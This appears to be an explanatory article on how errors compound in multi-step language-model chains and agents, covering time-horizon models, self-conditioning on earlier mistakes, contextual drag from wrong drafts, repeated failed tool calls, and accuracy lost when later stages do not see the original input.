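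Two studies offer explanations for how errors add up in long, repetitive tasks. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, accumulate until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula, which has only two adjustable numbers, matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some deviations. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an "accuracy cliff", a sharp drop that typically occurs at lengths between 10 and 300, far too short for the model to have run out of context. The study's statistical model links the correctness of each position in the output to that of every other position. Without those links, the statistical model predicts that accuracy decays exponentially.

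An early error can cause later ones, but this cannot lower the chance of completing a run without errors, because the run already has one. The later errors matter only if the run might otherwise have recovered from the first one.

### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the compounding argument to METR's measurements of AI agents. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates each agent's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the agent usually works several times faster than the human. METR does not count a batch of separate jobs as one long task. By the same logic, a bank that handles 1,000 messages with a three-stage chain runs that chain 1,000 times, rather than running one chain of 3,000 stages.

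Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a task would take a human. This model is *p*ⁿ with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth of it. METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15, which is close given the noise in the data. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of them necessary, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

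In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) reanalyzed the data with a model that lets the failure rate change during a task. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

> 2 to the power −(t/T)ᵏ

Here *k* is a shape parameter, unrelated to the count of key tokens. Ord's model is the case *k* = 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, which means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Ord accepted the result within weeks. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) puts *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The difference looks like this:

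| Task length | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| One-seventieth of the 50% horizon | 99% | 95% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% |

Agents are thus better at very long tasks than the half-life model implies, and worse at short ones. Hamilton suggests that they succeed by overcoming problems as they go. They may, but the mix of vague and clear messages described above would produce the same curve even if agents never recovered from an error. The hard tasks fail early, so the tasks that remain are easier and the average failure rate drops. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original essay. In the GPT-5 results, a third of tasks were always solved and a third never were, so differences between tasks quite likely explain at least part of the decline in the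 failure rate.

Minutes of human working time also can't be treated as equal steps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily again. A constant chance of failure per human minute cannot produce that plateau.

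### What correction does to the formula

The premise that nothing corrects an error does the most work in the pessimistic argument. Suppose that at each step a run that is on track goes wrong with probability *e*, and a run that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability *r*. What happens next depends only on whether the run is currently right or wrong, which makes this a Markov chain, the standard model of a process without memory. After *n* steps,

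> chance that the run is right = r/(r + e) + e/(r + e) · (1 − e − r)ⁿ

If *r* is zero, this reduces to the original formula, (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *r* is above zero, the second term shrinks toward zero and the chance of success levels off at *r*/(*r* + *e*). With an error rate of 1% and a 10% chance of recovery at each step, the chance of success never drops below 90.9%, while without recovery it falls to 37% after 100 steps.

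That is too optimistic for many real chains, because it assumes that an old error is as easy to fix as a new one. Jia and Mu's results suggest otherwise, since the model passed on more of their planted errors when more steps remained. The bank's stage 3 doesn't receive the customer's message, so it has almost no chance of recovering from a wrong department. Still, when rescue rates are as high as those in the planted-error experiments, an unmodified *p*ⁿ is a poor forecast. As Ferreira (2026) recalls in *Cognitive Cells*, John von Neumann proved that reliable computation is possible with unreliable parts if redundant copies vote at intervals.

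*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, also treats chain-of-thought reasoning as a Markov chain and bounds its error from above and below. Its main result is a limit on the depth of reasoning, which Guo puts at between 19 and 31 for 12 model architectures. Past that depth, accuracy falls faster than exponentially, and no amount of training helps. The proof assumes that the number and width of the model's layers limit how much information each reasoning step can move. Guo's remedy is to give the model tools, so the limit does not apply to a prompt chain in which ordinary software or a database does part of the work. The limit also seems to conflict with the running-total test, in which Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single response, although a lookup and an addition may not count as a step in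 Guo's sense.

Advice to keep chains short, such as "at most two steps", also depends on assumptions of this kind. If each step is right 90% of the time, *p*ⁿ gives 81% for two steps and 73% for three, so two steps is the limit if the whole run must be right at least 80% of the time. At 99% per step, the same target allows 22 steps. If steps are 90% accurate but a run that has gone wrong has an even chance of recovery at each step, the total never falls below 83%, so a chain of any length meets the target.

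### How long a task models can now complete

METR published its latest measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Early in 2025, the best model could complete tasks that take a human 59 minutes. Progress has also outrun optimistic forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that in January 2026 her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

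This contradicts the pessimistic 2023 forecast that long outputs are hopeless. If a week-long task requires 100,000 tokens, an error rate of 1% per token would make the chance of success practically zero. Even odds would require an error rate of about 0.0007%. Either token errors have become that rare, or most of them are harmless, or models correct them. The exponential formula could still hold in the first case, but the forecast is wrong in all three.

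The exact horizons are uncertain, but the trend is more reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to just over seven hours (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). The new task set includes longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

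Success on these tasks also does not transfer fully to messier work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data on real work inside two AI companies. Faisal reports that the time horizons on real work at 80% success were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while the extrapolations were 41 and 33 times as long.

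A bank would need a success rate far above 50% or even 80%, and at that level the pessimists are still partly right. If a model's 50% horizon is 40 hours and its failure rate is constant, its 99% horizon is about 35 minutes, but if *k* is 0.6, it is only two minutes. Hamilton found that his model and METR's usual curve fit the data about equally well, yet according to Ord their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

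## Why earlier mistakes in the context cause new ones

When Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Part of the decline came from self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context (all the text it receives before it answers) contains its own earlier mistakes.

Suppose the bank sorts a day's messages in one long conversation, so that each new message appears below all the earlier messages and answers. The model sends the 40th message to the wrong department. The 41st comes from a different customer with a different problem, so its correct department doesn't depend on the 40th. If the mistake on the 40th still makes the model more likely to get the 41st wrong, the effect is called self-conditioning.

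Self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes in the context cause new ones, adds to any errors the model inherits. An inherited error follows directly from an earlier wrong answer, such as "replacement card not working" after a wrong answer of "Cards". *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, calls inherited errors "cascade errors".

Accuracy also tends to fall as a context grows, even when everything in it is correct. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models given extra material checked their own work less often, and that the checks helped less. So a model might do worse on the bank's 400th message than on its first, even after 399 correct answers. To isolate self-conditioning, a researcher has to keep the context the same length and change only the number of errors in it.

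### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to the running total and replied with only the new total. The dictionary stayed in the prompt, so the model needed no outside knowledge, and each word determined exactly what to do next. Models made almost no errors when the researchers tested lookup and addition separately, but had difficulty doing both while keeping track of the total.

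They scored each turn by whether the model correctly updated its previous answer, even if that previous answer was wrong. The run below is invented, but its words and numbers come from their prompt.

| Turn | Word | Number | True total | Model's answer | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | Correct |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 47 | Wrong |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | −17 | Correct |
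| 4 | cable | −32 | −39 | −59 | Wrong |

At turn 3 the model subtracted 64 correctly, and its answer is wrong only because it started from 47. At turn 4 it made a new mistake, because it should have gone from −17 to −49. This scoring does not count an early mistake against every later turn, so any fall in accuracy reflects new mistakes.

The researchers then replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the past answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start because the conversation had grown longer. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Length cannot explain this further drop, since the conversation was equally long in every version.

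Larger models handled long histories better, but not mistakes in them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy also dropped as the researchers added mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of how language models learn. Training teaches a model to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and after many wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. The same ability to continue a pattern lets a model pick up a task from a few examples, and larger models are better at this.

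### Thinking, self-checking and a shorter history

The Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before they answer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, trained them to do this. In thinking mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern and more likely to do the task correctly. The software also removed earlier reasoning from the history, which may have helped the models treat each turn separately. The researchers read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

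Even when told to think step by step, Google's Gemma 3 models, which had no thinking mode, made more mistakes after a history with errors. Altering only the answers in the history would make them contradict the reasoning written above them. The researchers therefore used a program to generate faulty reasoning that matched the altered answers, and the effect remained.

They also told models to check the previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. This raised the Gemma models' accuracy at first, but the checks made the context fill up sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

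Gemma 3 12B sustained its performance for longer as researchers shortened the window of recent turns it could see. This method suits a running total because the latest answer sums up everything before it. But a short window also hides the earlier words the model would need to correct a wrong total, so it should reduce new errors while making inherited ones permanent.

### Evidence from other tasks

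Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of AI agents. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These figures are rough because deciding whether a step in such a task was wrong often takes judgment.

Comparing runs with and without errors gives firmer numbers but weaker evidence about causes. In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), GPT-5 used code to work on math problems and succeeded in 90.9% of runs without an execution error and 61.5% of runs with at least one. Hard problems could cause both the errors and the failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes this problem with most evidence of this kind, but accepts experiments that alter the history as evidence of a causal effect.

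*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about videos over several turns. Deleting a model's own earlier replies before the final answer raised accuracy in all six, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from the shorter context, but the study also found that wrong replies pulled later answers in their direction. In *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), inserting a "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question shifted the odds of its answer to a different question that followed.

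### Contextual drag

Many systems ask a model to improve on a failed attempt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing the attempt helps. They gave 11 reasoning models problems with one or two wrong draft solutions each, and told the models to check each draft and then solve the problem. The eight tasks were four math contests, two sets of knowledge questions, a code test and a number puzzle. The drafts came from the three open models that did best on each task, so a model sometimes saw its own work and sometimes another model's. The researchers kept only problems that these three models sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

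Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on the math contests. The table shows simple averages over the four contests, which had 60 problems in total.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | One wrong draft, labeled incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | Not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 31% |
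| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 19% |

The two strongest models lost only two or three points, a small difference on 60 problems. The researchers did not test them on the other four tasks, where open models often lost more than 20 points. The longer prompt cannot explain the losses, because adding correct drafts generally raised accuracy.

The last column shows the results when the prompt stated repeatedly that the draft was incorrect. Nemotron-32B and Qwen3-32B recovered part of their loss, GPT-OSS-20B hardly changed, and GPT-OSS-120B did even worse than without the label. Even when a model found the error itself, it did not always recover fully. In runs where GPT-OSS-20B correctly rejected the draft, it solved only 28.5% of the problems from one contest, compared with 51.9% without a draft.

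Models that reject a draft may still follow its structure. Cheng and colleagues measured this with the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24. With 2, 3, 4 and 6, for example, a wrong draft might be (6 + 2) × 4 − 3, which makes 29. Swapping two numbers gives (6 + 2) × 3 − 4, which has the same structure and makes 20. A correct answer, 6 × 4 × (3 − 2), has a different structure. The researchers represented each expression as a tree and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Answers written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than answers written without it, even when the researchers removed the prompt line allowing the model to reuse sound ideas.

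Cleaning up the draft helped only partly. In the more reliable of two methods, the model first outlined a strategy for the problem and then kept only the steps of the draft that seemed correct and useful. This raised Qwen3-32B's score on science questions from 34% to 58%, matching its score without a draft. On the code test, its score rose only from 55% to 63%, compared with 76% without a draft. Cleaning also takes at least twice as much computation. Leaving the draft out takes less computation and avoids the loss of accuracy entirely, so cleaning makes sense only if the draft contains something worth keeping.

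The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. Its accuracy when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on one contest, but by less than seven points on each of the other three. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

### Why thinking helped in one study and not in the other

Sinha and colleagues found that past mistakes did not affect thinking models, while Cheng and colleagues found large losses. Both studies tested Qwen3 models in thinking mode and removed the private reasoning from earlier answers, so neither the choice of models nor leftover reasoning explains the difference.

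The past mistakes in the two studies were very different. In the running-sum task, they were bare numbers from earlier turns. A thinking model could ignore them and add up the words again, since all the words were still in the conversation. In the contextual drag study, each mistake was a draft that argued in full for a wrong answer to the same problem the model had to solve, and the prompt told the model to check it. Removing that instruction did not restore accuracy, so having the draft in the context seems to be enough to lower it.

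Task difficulty probably matters too. One lookup and one addition are easy for a thinking model, whereas Cheng and colleagues chose problems that good models often fail. Jia and Mu also found that planted errors did more harm on harder questions. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models correctly kept a simple counter that went up by one each time, over runs in which the running sum breaks down.

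Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, inserted a wrong answer to a problem as the model's own earlier reply and then asked the same problem again. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38% worse on math and 40% worse on coding. The inserted math replies contained only an answer, so a mistake about the same problem can do harm even without reasoning to support it. In further tests, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes grew from one to five.

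The two main results are therefore compatible. Thinking seems to protect a model from mistakes it can ignore, such as wrong answers to other questions, but less so from a plausible wrong solution to the current question. Neither study varied these factors separately, for instance by showing a thinking model wrong solutions to other hard problems, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

### Agents that repeat a failed call

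An agent acts by writing tool calls, short lines of text that instruct software to do something, such as create a calendar event. When a call fails, the software usually adds the call and its error message to the history and prompts the model to continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this record discourages the model from making the same call again. In six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the record made the model more likely to repeat the call. Among four possible calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

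To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." This separates two effects:

> change in log-probability of the failed call = effect of the call's text + effect of the error message

For SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model tested, the total increase was 13.91, of which 11.67 came from having the text of the failed call in the history, which the model tends to copy. The error message added the other 2.24, when it should have made the failed call less likely. This may be because it repeated the tool's name and the faulty input. In a second test, with faulty Python programs, the error messages did discourage repetition a little, but the text of the program encouraged it far more.

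Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks and varied what it saw after a failure.

| What the model saw after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failed call |
|---|---|---|
| The call and its error message | 42% | 31% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| A short description of the failure in place of the call | 33% | 16% |
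| Nothing, because the software deleted the attempt | 33% | 80% |
| The call and its error message, with exact repeats blocked | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the failed attempt led to the most repetition because it restored the exact context that had produced the mistake. The model always chose the most likely next token, so it made the same call again. A model that picks tokens partly at random could make a different call. Blocking repeated calls reduced repetition the most but did not solve any more tasks, because a model of this size often fails for other reasons. The instruction raised the success rate, but Gumaan found no clear effect on repetition and no explanation for the gain. The copying effect was weaker in the larger model of each family and may not occur in models hundreds of times the size.

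Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, used data on software repair tasks to argue for clearing the context before a retry. If three attempts at a task were independent, at least one should succeed 98.6% of the time, but the observed figure was 81.2%. Yang's model accounts for the gap by assuming that a failed attempt left in the context makes errors 7.1 times as likely at each step. However, differences in difficulty between tasks could explain part of the gap, so 7.1 may overstate the harm.

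### When the record is clean but the world is not

A wrong tool call may also have changed something outside the conversation, such as a database entry or a payment. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied 319 cases in which an agent had saved a wrong value while filling in a plan, such as the wrong meal in a weekly schedule. The researchers left the wrong value in the plan, edited the agent's history, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured recovery as the share of the next two or three unfinished entries that were correct at the end.

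| History given to the new model | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a truthful note naming the error and the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten to show that the agent had saved the correct value | 43.7% |

Rewriting the history to contain the correct value produced worse results than leaving it unedited. This may be partly because a model is less likely to revisit an entry that its context presents as finished. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the rewriting did more total harm to the other entries than to the one it falsified, and the researchers have no explanation for that.

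The truthful note helped mainly because it supplied the answer. In a separate test, a note with only the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points, while a note that pointed out the error without correcting it had no clear effect. Real systems often detect an error without having the correct value, so a note will probably help them less.

In a second experiment, the researchers paused an agent just after it had written to the database of a simulated set of everyday apps. They either kept the change or undid it, and told the next model either that the step had succeeded or that it had failed. The table shows how often that model completed the whole task.

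| State of the database | Record reports success | Record reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change present | 48.9% | 38.5% |

The models did better when the record was true. A false report of failure also led them to repeat a step they had already completed, which at a bank could mean paying the same refund twice. In tasks where the step had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure report, compared with 4% after a true success report.

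### Clearing, keeping or annotating a failed attempt

If an attempt is known to be wrong and has changed nothing outside the conversation, it is usually safest to remove it from the context. For example, if a reviewer rejects the answer "Cards" before stage 2 runs, the bank can call stage 1 again without showing it the rejected answer. Something else in the call should change, or the model may give the same answer. The software could allow more randomness, use a different prompt, or add a fact the reviewer has confirmed, such as "The customer is reporting a double charge."

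Often nobody knows whether the attempt was wrong. Let *q* be the probability that it was. Let *A* be the model's accuracy when it starts afresh, *W* its accuracy with a wrong attempt in view, and *C* its accuracy with a correct one. Keeping the attempt gives an expected accuracy of (1 − *q*)·*C* + *q*·*W*, which is better than *A* when

> q < (C − A) / (C − W)

For Qwen3-32B on the math contests, *A* is 52% and *W* is 36%. If *C* were 90%, keeping the attempt would help unless it was more than 70% likely to be wrong. For GPT-OSS-20B, where wrong drafts do more harm, the limit would be 54%. The value of *C* is an assumption, and the formula treats problems as equally hard whether or not the first attempt failed. Still, the estimates are a reason for a bank not to discard every doubtful answer, especially if bad answers have little effect on its model.

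When an attempt has changed something in the world, the history must record the change. If stage 3 has already ordered a new card for the customer who was charged twice, deleting that step from the history does not cancel the order. The next call should include a note such as "We ordered a new card by mistake and have not canceled it. The customer needs a refund for a duplicate charge." Gumaan's results suggest that, at least for small models, such a note should replace the failed call. However, Pakhomov and colleagues added their note beside the original error, so they did not test whether removing the error's wording would help further. If it is unclear whether an action took effect, the software should check the current state before writing the note.

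It can also help to clear successful answers from the context when the next item does not depend on them. Handling each customer's message in a separate call prevents self-conditioning between customers and adds little overhead beyond repeating the instructions. On a retry, the software should keep the customer's message, whatever else it removes.

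## What is lost when a stage cannot see the original input

An accurate intermediate output can still mislead the next stage. Suppose the bank's first stage writes a one-line summary instead of picking a department, and the later stages see only that summary. For the customer with the double charge, stage 1 writes "The customer recently received a replacement card." This is true, but it leaves out the double charge. Stage 2 picks "replacement card not working", stage 3 sends a new card, and the customer gets no refund, just as when stage 1 wrongly answered "Cards".

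An omission is harder to find than a false statement. A reviewer who checks the summary against the customer's message will find nothing false in it, and the later stages don't have the message to compare it with. The propagation rate also misses omissions because it covers only cases with a wrong intermediate output. If the developer marks the summary as correct, the failure lowers *c* in the two-stage formula (the accuracy after a correct first stage) and is attributed to stage 2 instead of stage 1.

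### The same chain with and without the problem

*The Decomposition Tax*, from September 2026, measured how much accuracy chains lose in this way. The researchers tested 21 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with 1 to 24 billion parameters, from nine organizations. The problems came from GSM-Hard, a harder rewrite of the GSM8K arithmetic problems, and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Each combination of model, chain and question set covered 200 problems.

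The main chain has four stages. The first lists the quantities and the question, the second writes the expressions to compute, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format. In one version, each later stage received only the previous stage's output. In the other, the software also added the original problem to the prompt, which the researchers call re-grounding. The model, stages, instructions and output length limit stayed the same. The difference in accuracy between the two versions is the "decomposition tax", the accuracy lost when later stages don't receive the original problem. For comparison, each model also solved the problems in a single call.

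| Model, on MATH-500 | Chain without the problem | Chain with the problem | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Gemma-3-12B lost 40.5 percentage points, the most of any model in the main tests. The other three models, the newest in the study, still lost between 10 and 37 points. One model could not run under the same output limit. Of the other 20, 17 had a loss clearly above zero on MATH-500 and 16 did on GSM-Hard.

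The researchers ran 118 main tests on three chains. With that many tests, some will look significant by chance, so they applied two corrections. Seventy results remained significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, and 54 under the stricter Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive. The researchers defined this group of tests only after about a third of the study's result files existed, which makes the counts somewhat less convincing. The grouping doesn't affect the size of a measured loss, such as one of 40 points.

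Re-grounding also makes the prompt longer, which might help by itself. To check, the researchers ran a placebo test with three models on GSM-Hard, replacing all but at most one word of the added problem with blanks. The placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem, but accuracy fell by half a point to one point. They did not run a placebo test on MATH-500. They also did not let the chain without the problem spend the extra tokens on more reasoning, so they cannot rule out that this would have helped too.

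Showing a stage half of the problem recovered almost none of the gain from showing all of it, although the researchers had predicted at least 30%. Showing three quarters recovered between 15% and 40%. This may be because a mathematics problem with one condition missing usually can't be solved. If so, a developer who passes on an excerpt to save tokens risks losing most of the benefit.

When a single call was more than five points more accurate than the chain without the original problem, re-grounding closed a median of 63% of the gap. Over all 444 comparisons, however, the re-grounded chains were still 7.0 points less accurate on average than a single call, and it was usually better not to split the task for these problems.

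The losses are probably smaller outside mathematics. The researchers could make only four clean comparisons with a non-mathematical task, using two models, but the loss was smaller in all four. In one chain, Qwen2.5-7B lost 27.0 points on mathematics and 7.5 on the other task. The researchers also cite an experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), who had a model split questions into subquestions. The model was right 85.6% of the time when it answered the subquestions in one context and 81.8% when it answered each in a new one. That experiment also changed the number of calls, so missing information may not explain the whole 3.8-point difference.

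### What a handover keeps and drops

Suppose the original problem is "Ann has 12 apples, three more than Ben. How many do they have together?" A stage that lists the quantities might write "12 apples; 3 apples; find the total." Every item is true, but the next stage cannot work out from the list that Ben has nine apples, and it may well answer 15 instead of 21.

*The Decomposition Tax* tested this kind of loss by changing one stage's instruction. In the condensing version, the stage had to output "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". The preserving version added "every relationship stated between them". The output was either a list or prose. For Gemma-3-12B on MATH-500 in a three-stage chain, the losses in percentage points were:

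| What the stage had to keep | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Across the nine models in this test, dropping the relationships lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points, and writing a list instead of prose lowered them by 5.2. Doing both lowered scores by more than the sum of the two effects. One possible reason is that a prose restatement keeps some relationships in its grammar ("three more than Ben") even when they aren't requested, while a bare list has no natural place for them.

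The evidence for keeping the relationships is stronger than the evidence for avoiding lists. When the stage had to write a list, telling it to keep the relationships reduced the loss for all nine models on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard. The choice between list and prose made little difference for three of the four models on GSM-Hard. Lists are also easier for software to read, which may matter more to a developer than a few points of accuracy.

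The size of the loss depends on how the prompts are worded. When the researchers removed the mathematical vocabulary from every prompt in the three-stage chain, the loss from a condensed list shrank by 11.5 to 35 points in each of the seven models that had shown a loss. In a four-stage chain, the loss remained in four of five models after the same change.

The loss also depends on whether the receiving stage can reason before it answers. In the four-stage chain, a stage that could output only the expressions to compute lost more than one that could reason step by step first, for 10 of 11 models on each question set. The bank's stage 2 has the same disadvantage, because it must "answer with the issue type only".

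### Where to show the original input again

Showing the original input to a late stage can help more than showing it to an earlier one, even though the earlier stage could pass the benefit on. In one experiment, the first stage of a chain restated the whole problem, the second condensed it and the third solved it. Showing the original problem to only the third stage worked better than showing it to only the second for all seven models, on both question sets. Gemma-3-12B gained 25.0 points on MATH-500 when every later stage saw the problem, and 23.5 when only the third did.

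Re-grounding the second stage, by giving it the original input, did not help because that stage already had a full restatement and still had to condense it. On MATH-500, re-grounding lowered accuracy for all seven models, by 0.5 to 7.0 points, but on GSM-Hard it did so for only three of the seven. The reason for the drop is unclear. When the researchers moved the condensing handover to the start of the chain, both later stages came after the loss of information, and re-grounding either one helped about equally. They had predicted a larger gain from re-grounding the earlier stage.

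Their most ambitious rule, that a condensed handover harms the next stage only if that stage must answer without reasoning, also failed. Before running two new chains, they recorded seven predictions, four of which would decide between this rule and a simpler one based only on the handover. Three of the four results went against the rule, and the fourth test was void. In one of the new chains, two stages each received a condensed list. Gemma-3-12B gained 46.0 points from re-grounding the stage that could reason and only 9.0 from re-grounding the one that could not. The stage that could reason did most of the solving, which may be why seeing the original problem helped it more.

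Other predictions were also wrong. An early one was that chains with preserving handovers would lose at most two points, but Qwen3-4B lost 34.0. Another was that newer models would lose accuracy for the same reasons as older ones. On MATH-500, the older models lost more from what the handover left out than from a ban on reasoning in the next stage, but the newer Gemma-4-12B lost 14.3 points from the ban and only 1.3 from the condensed handover. Given these failed predictions, giving the original input back to one stage at a time and measuring the result is safer than guessing which stage needs it.

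In the bank's original chain, stages 1 and 2 both see the message, but stage 3 sees only two labels. Suppose a customer writes, "I was charged twice by a shop I have never used." The labels "Payments" and "duplicate charge" are both accurate, and a refund would be a reasonable response to them. But someone else may be using the card, so the bank should block the card. Stage 3 can detect this possibility only if its prompt includes the message. Improving stage 2 would not help much, because it still has to reduce the message to a single label.

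### A month without its year

The same problem occurred in a chain of two prompts built to find out when French hospital patients received a diagnosis or developed a symptom (Bannour, Assié and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging Generative Large Language Models for Temporal Relation Extraction*). The first stage extracts the dates that belong to a given disease or symptom from a clinical report. The second converts them to a standard format, such as 2021-07-01, without seeing the surrounding text.

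When the first stage extracted "July", the second returned "0001-07-01", which is July of the year 1 instead of 2021. The first stage had copied the date accurately, and a reader of the full report could have supplied the year. Bannour and colleagues attribute the error to both the missing text and the prompt, which gave no guidance on incomplete dates. Most of the second stage's errors were of this kind. The researchers did not test supplying the missing text and improving the prompt separately, so it is unclear whether a better prompt would have been enough.

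Overall, the handover caused little visible loss of accuracy. The researchers tested the chain on 42 reports and scored it by F1, which combines the share of extracted dates that were right with the share of true dates the chain found. With one of the best prompts for Qwen2.5, the score for rare diseases was 0.72 both before and after conversion, and the score for symptoms rose from 0.59 to 0.61. The researchers conclude that few errors propagated. However, conversion also corrected some apparent errors, because a date the first stage had written in the wrong form could match the reference once it was standardized. These gains may have hidden some losses, so a stable score does not prove that the second stage made few mistakes.

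### Chains against single prompts

Whether a chain beats a single prompt depends on the task and on how researchers define success. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models a five-step data analysis, from merging 12 files of government appointments in New Brunswick to drawing a chart. The models wrote either one program for the whole job or a separate program for each step, with each program reading the file saved by the previous one. Each model made 10 attempts with each approach at each of four randomness settings, for a total of 480 attempts.

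Gemini Flash 3 completed the job in 100% of attempts with one prompt and in 0% with five. All of its five-prompt attempts failed at step 2 because the program handled a file path incorrectly. The error occurred at a handover, but it was not caused by missing information. A single retry with the error message might well have fixed it, but the study did not allow retries. The study also measured correctness separately from completion. None of the chained attempts that finished produced a result strong enough to change a human analyst's conclusion, while a few single-prompt attempts did. The study covers only one task, so its main lesson is narrow: without retries, each additional handover is another place where the whole job can stop.

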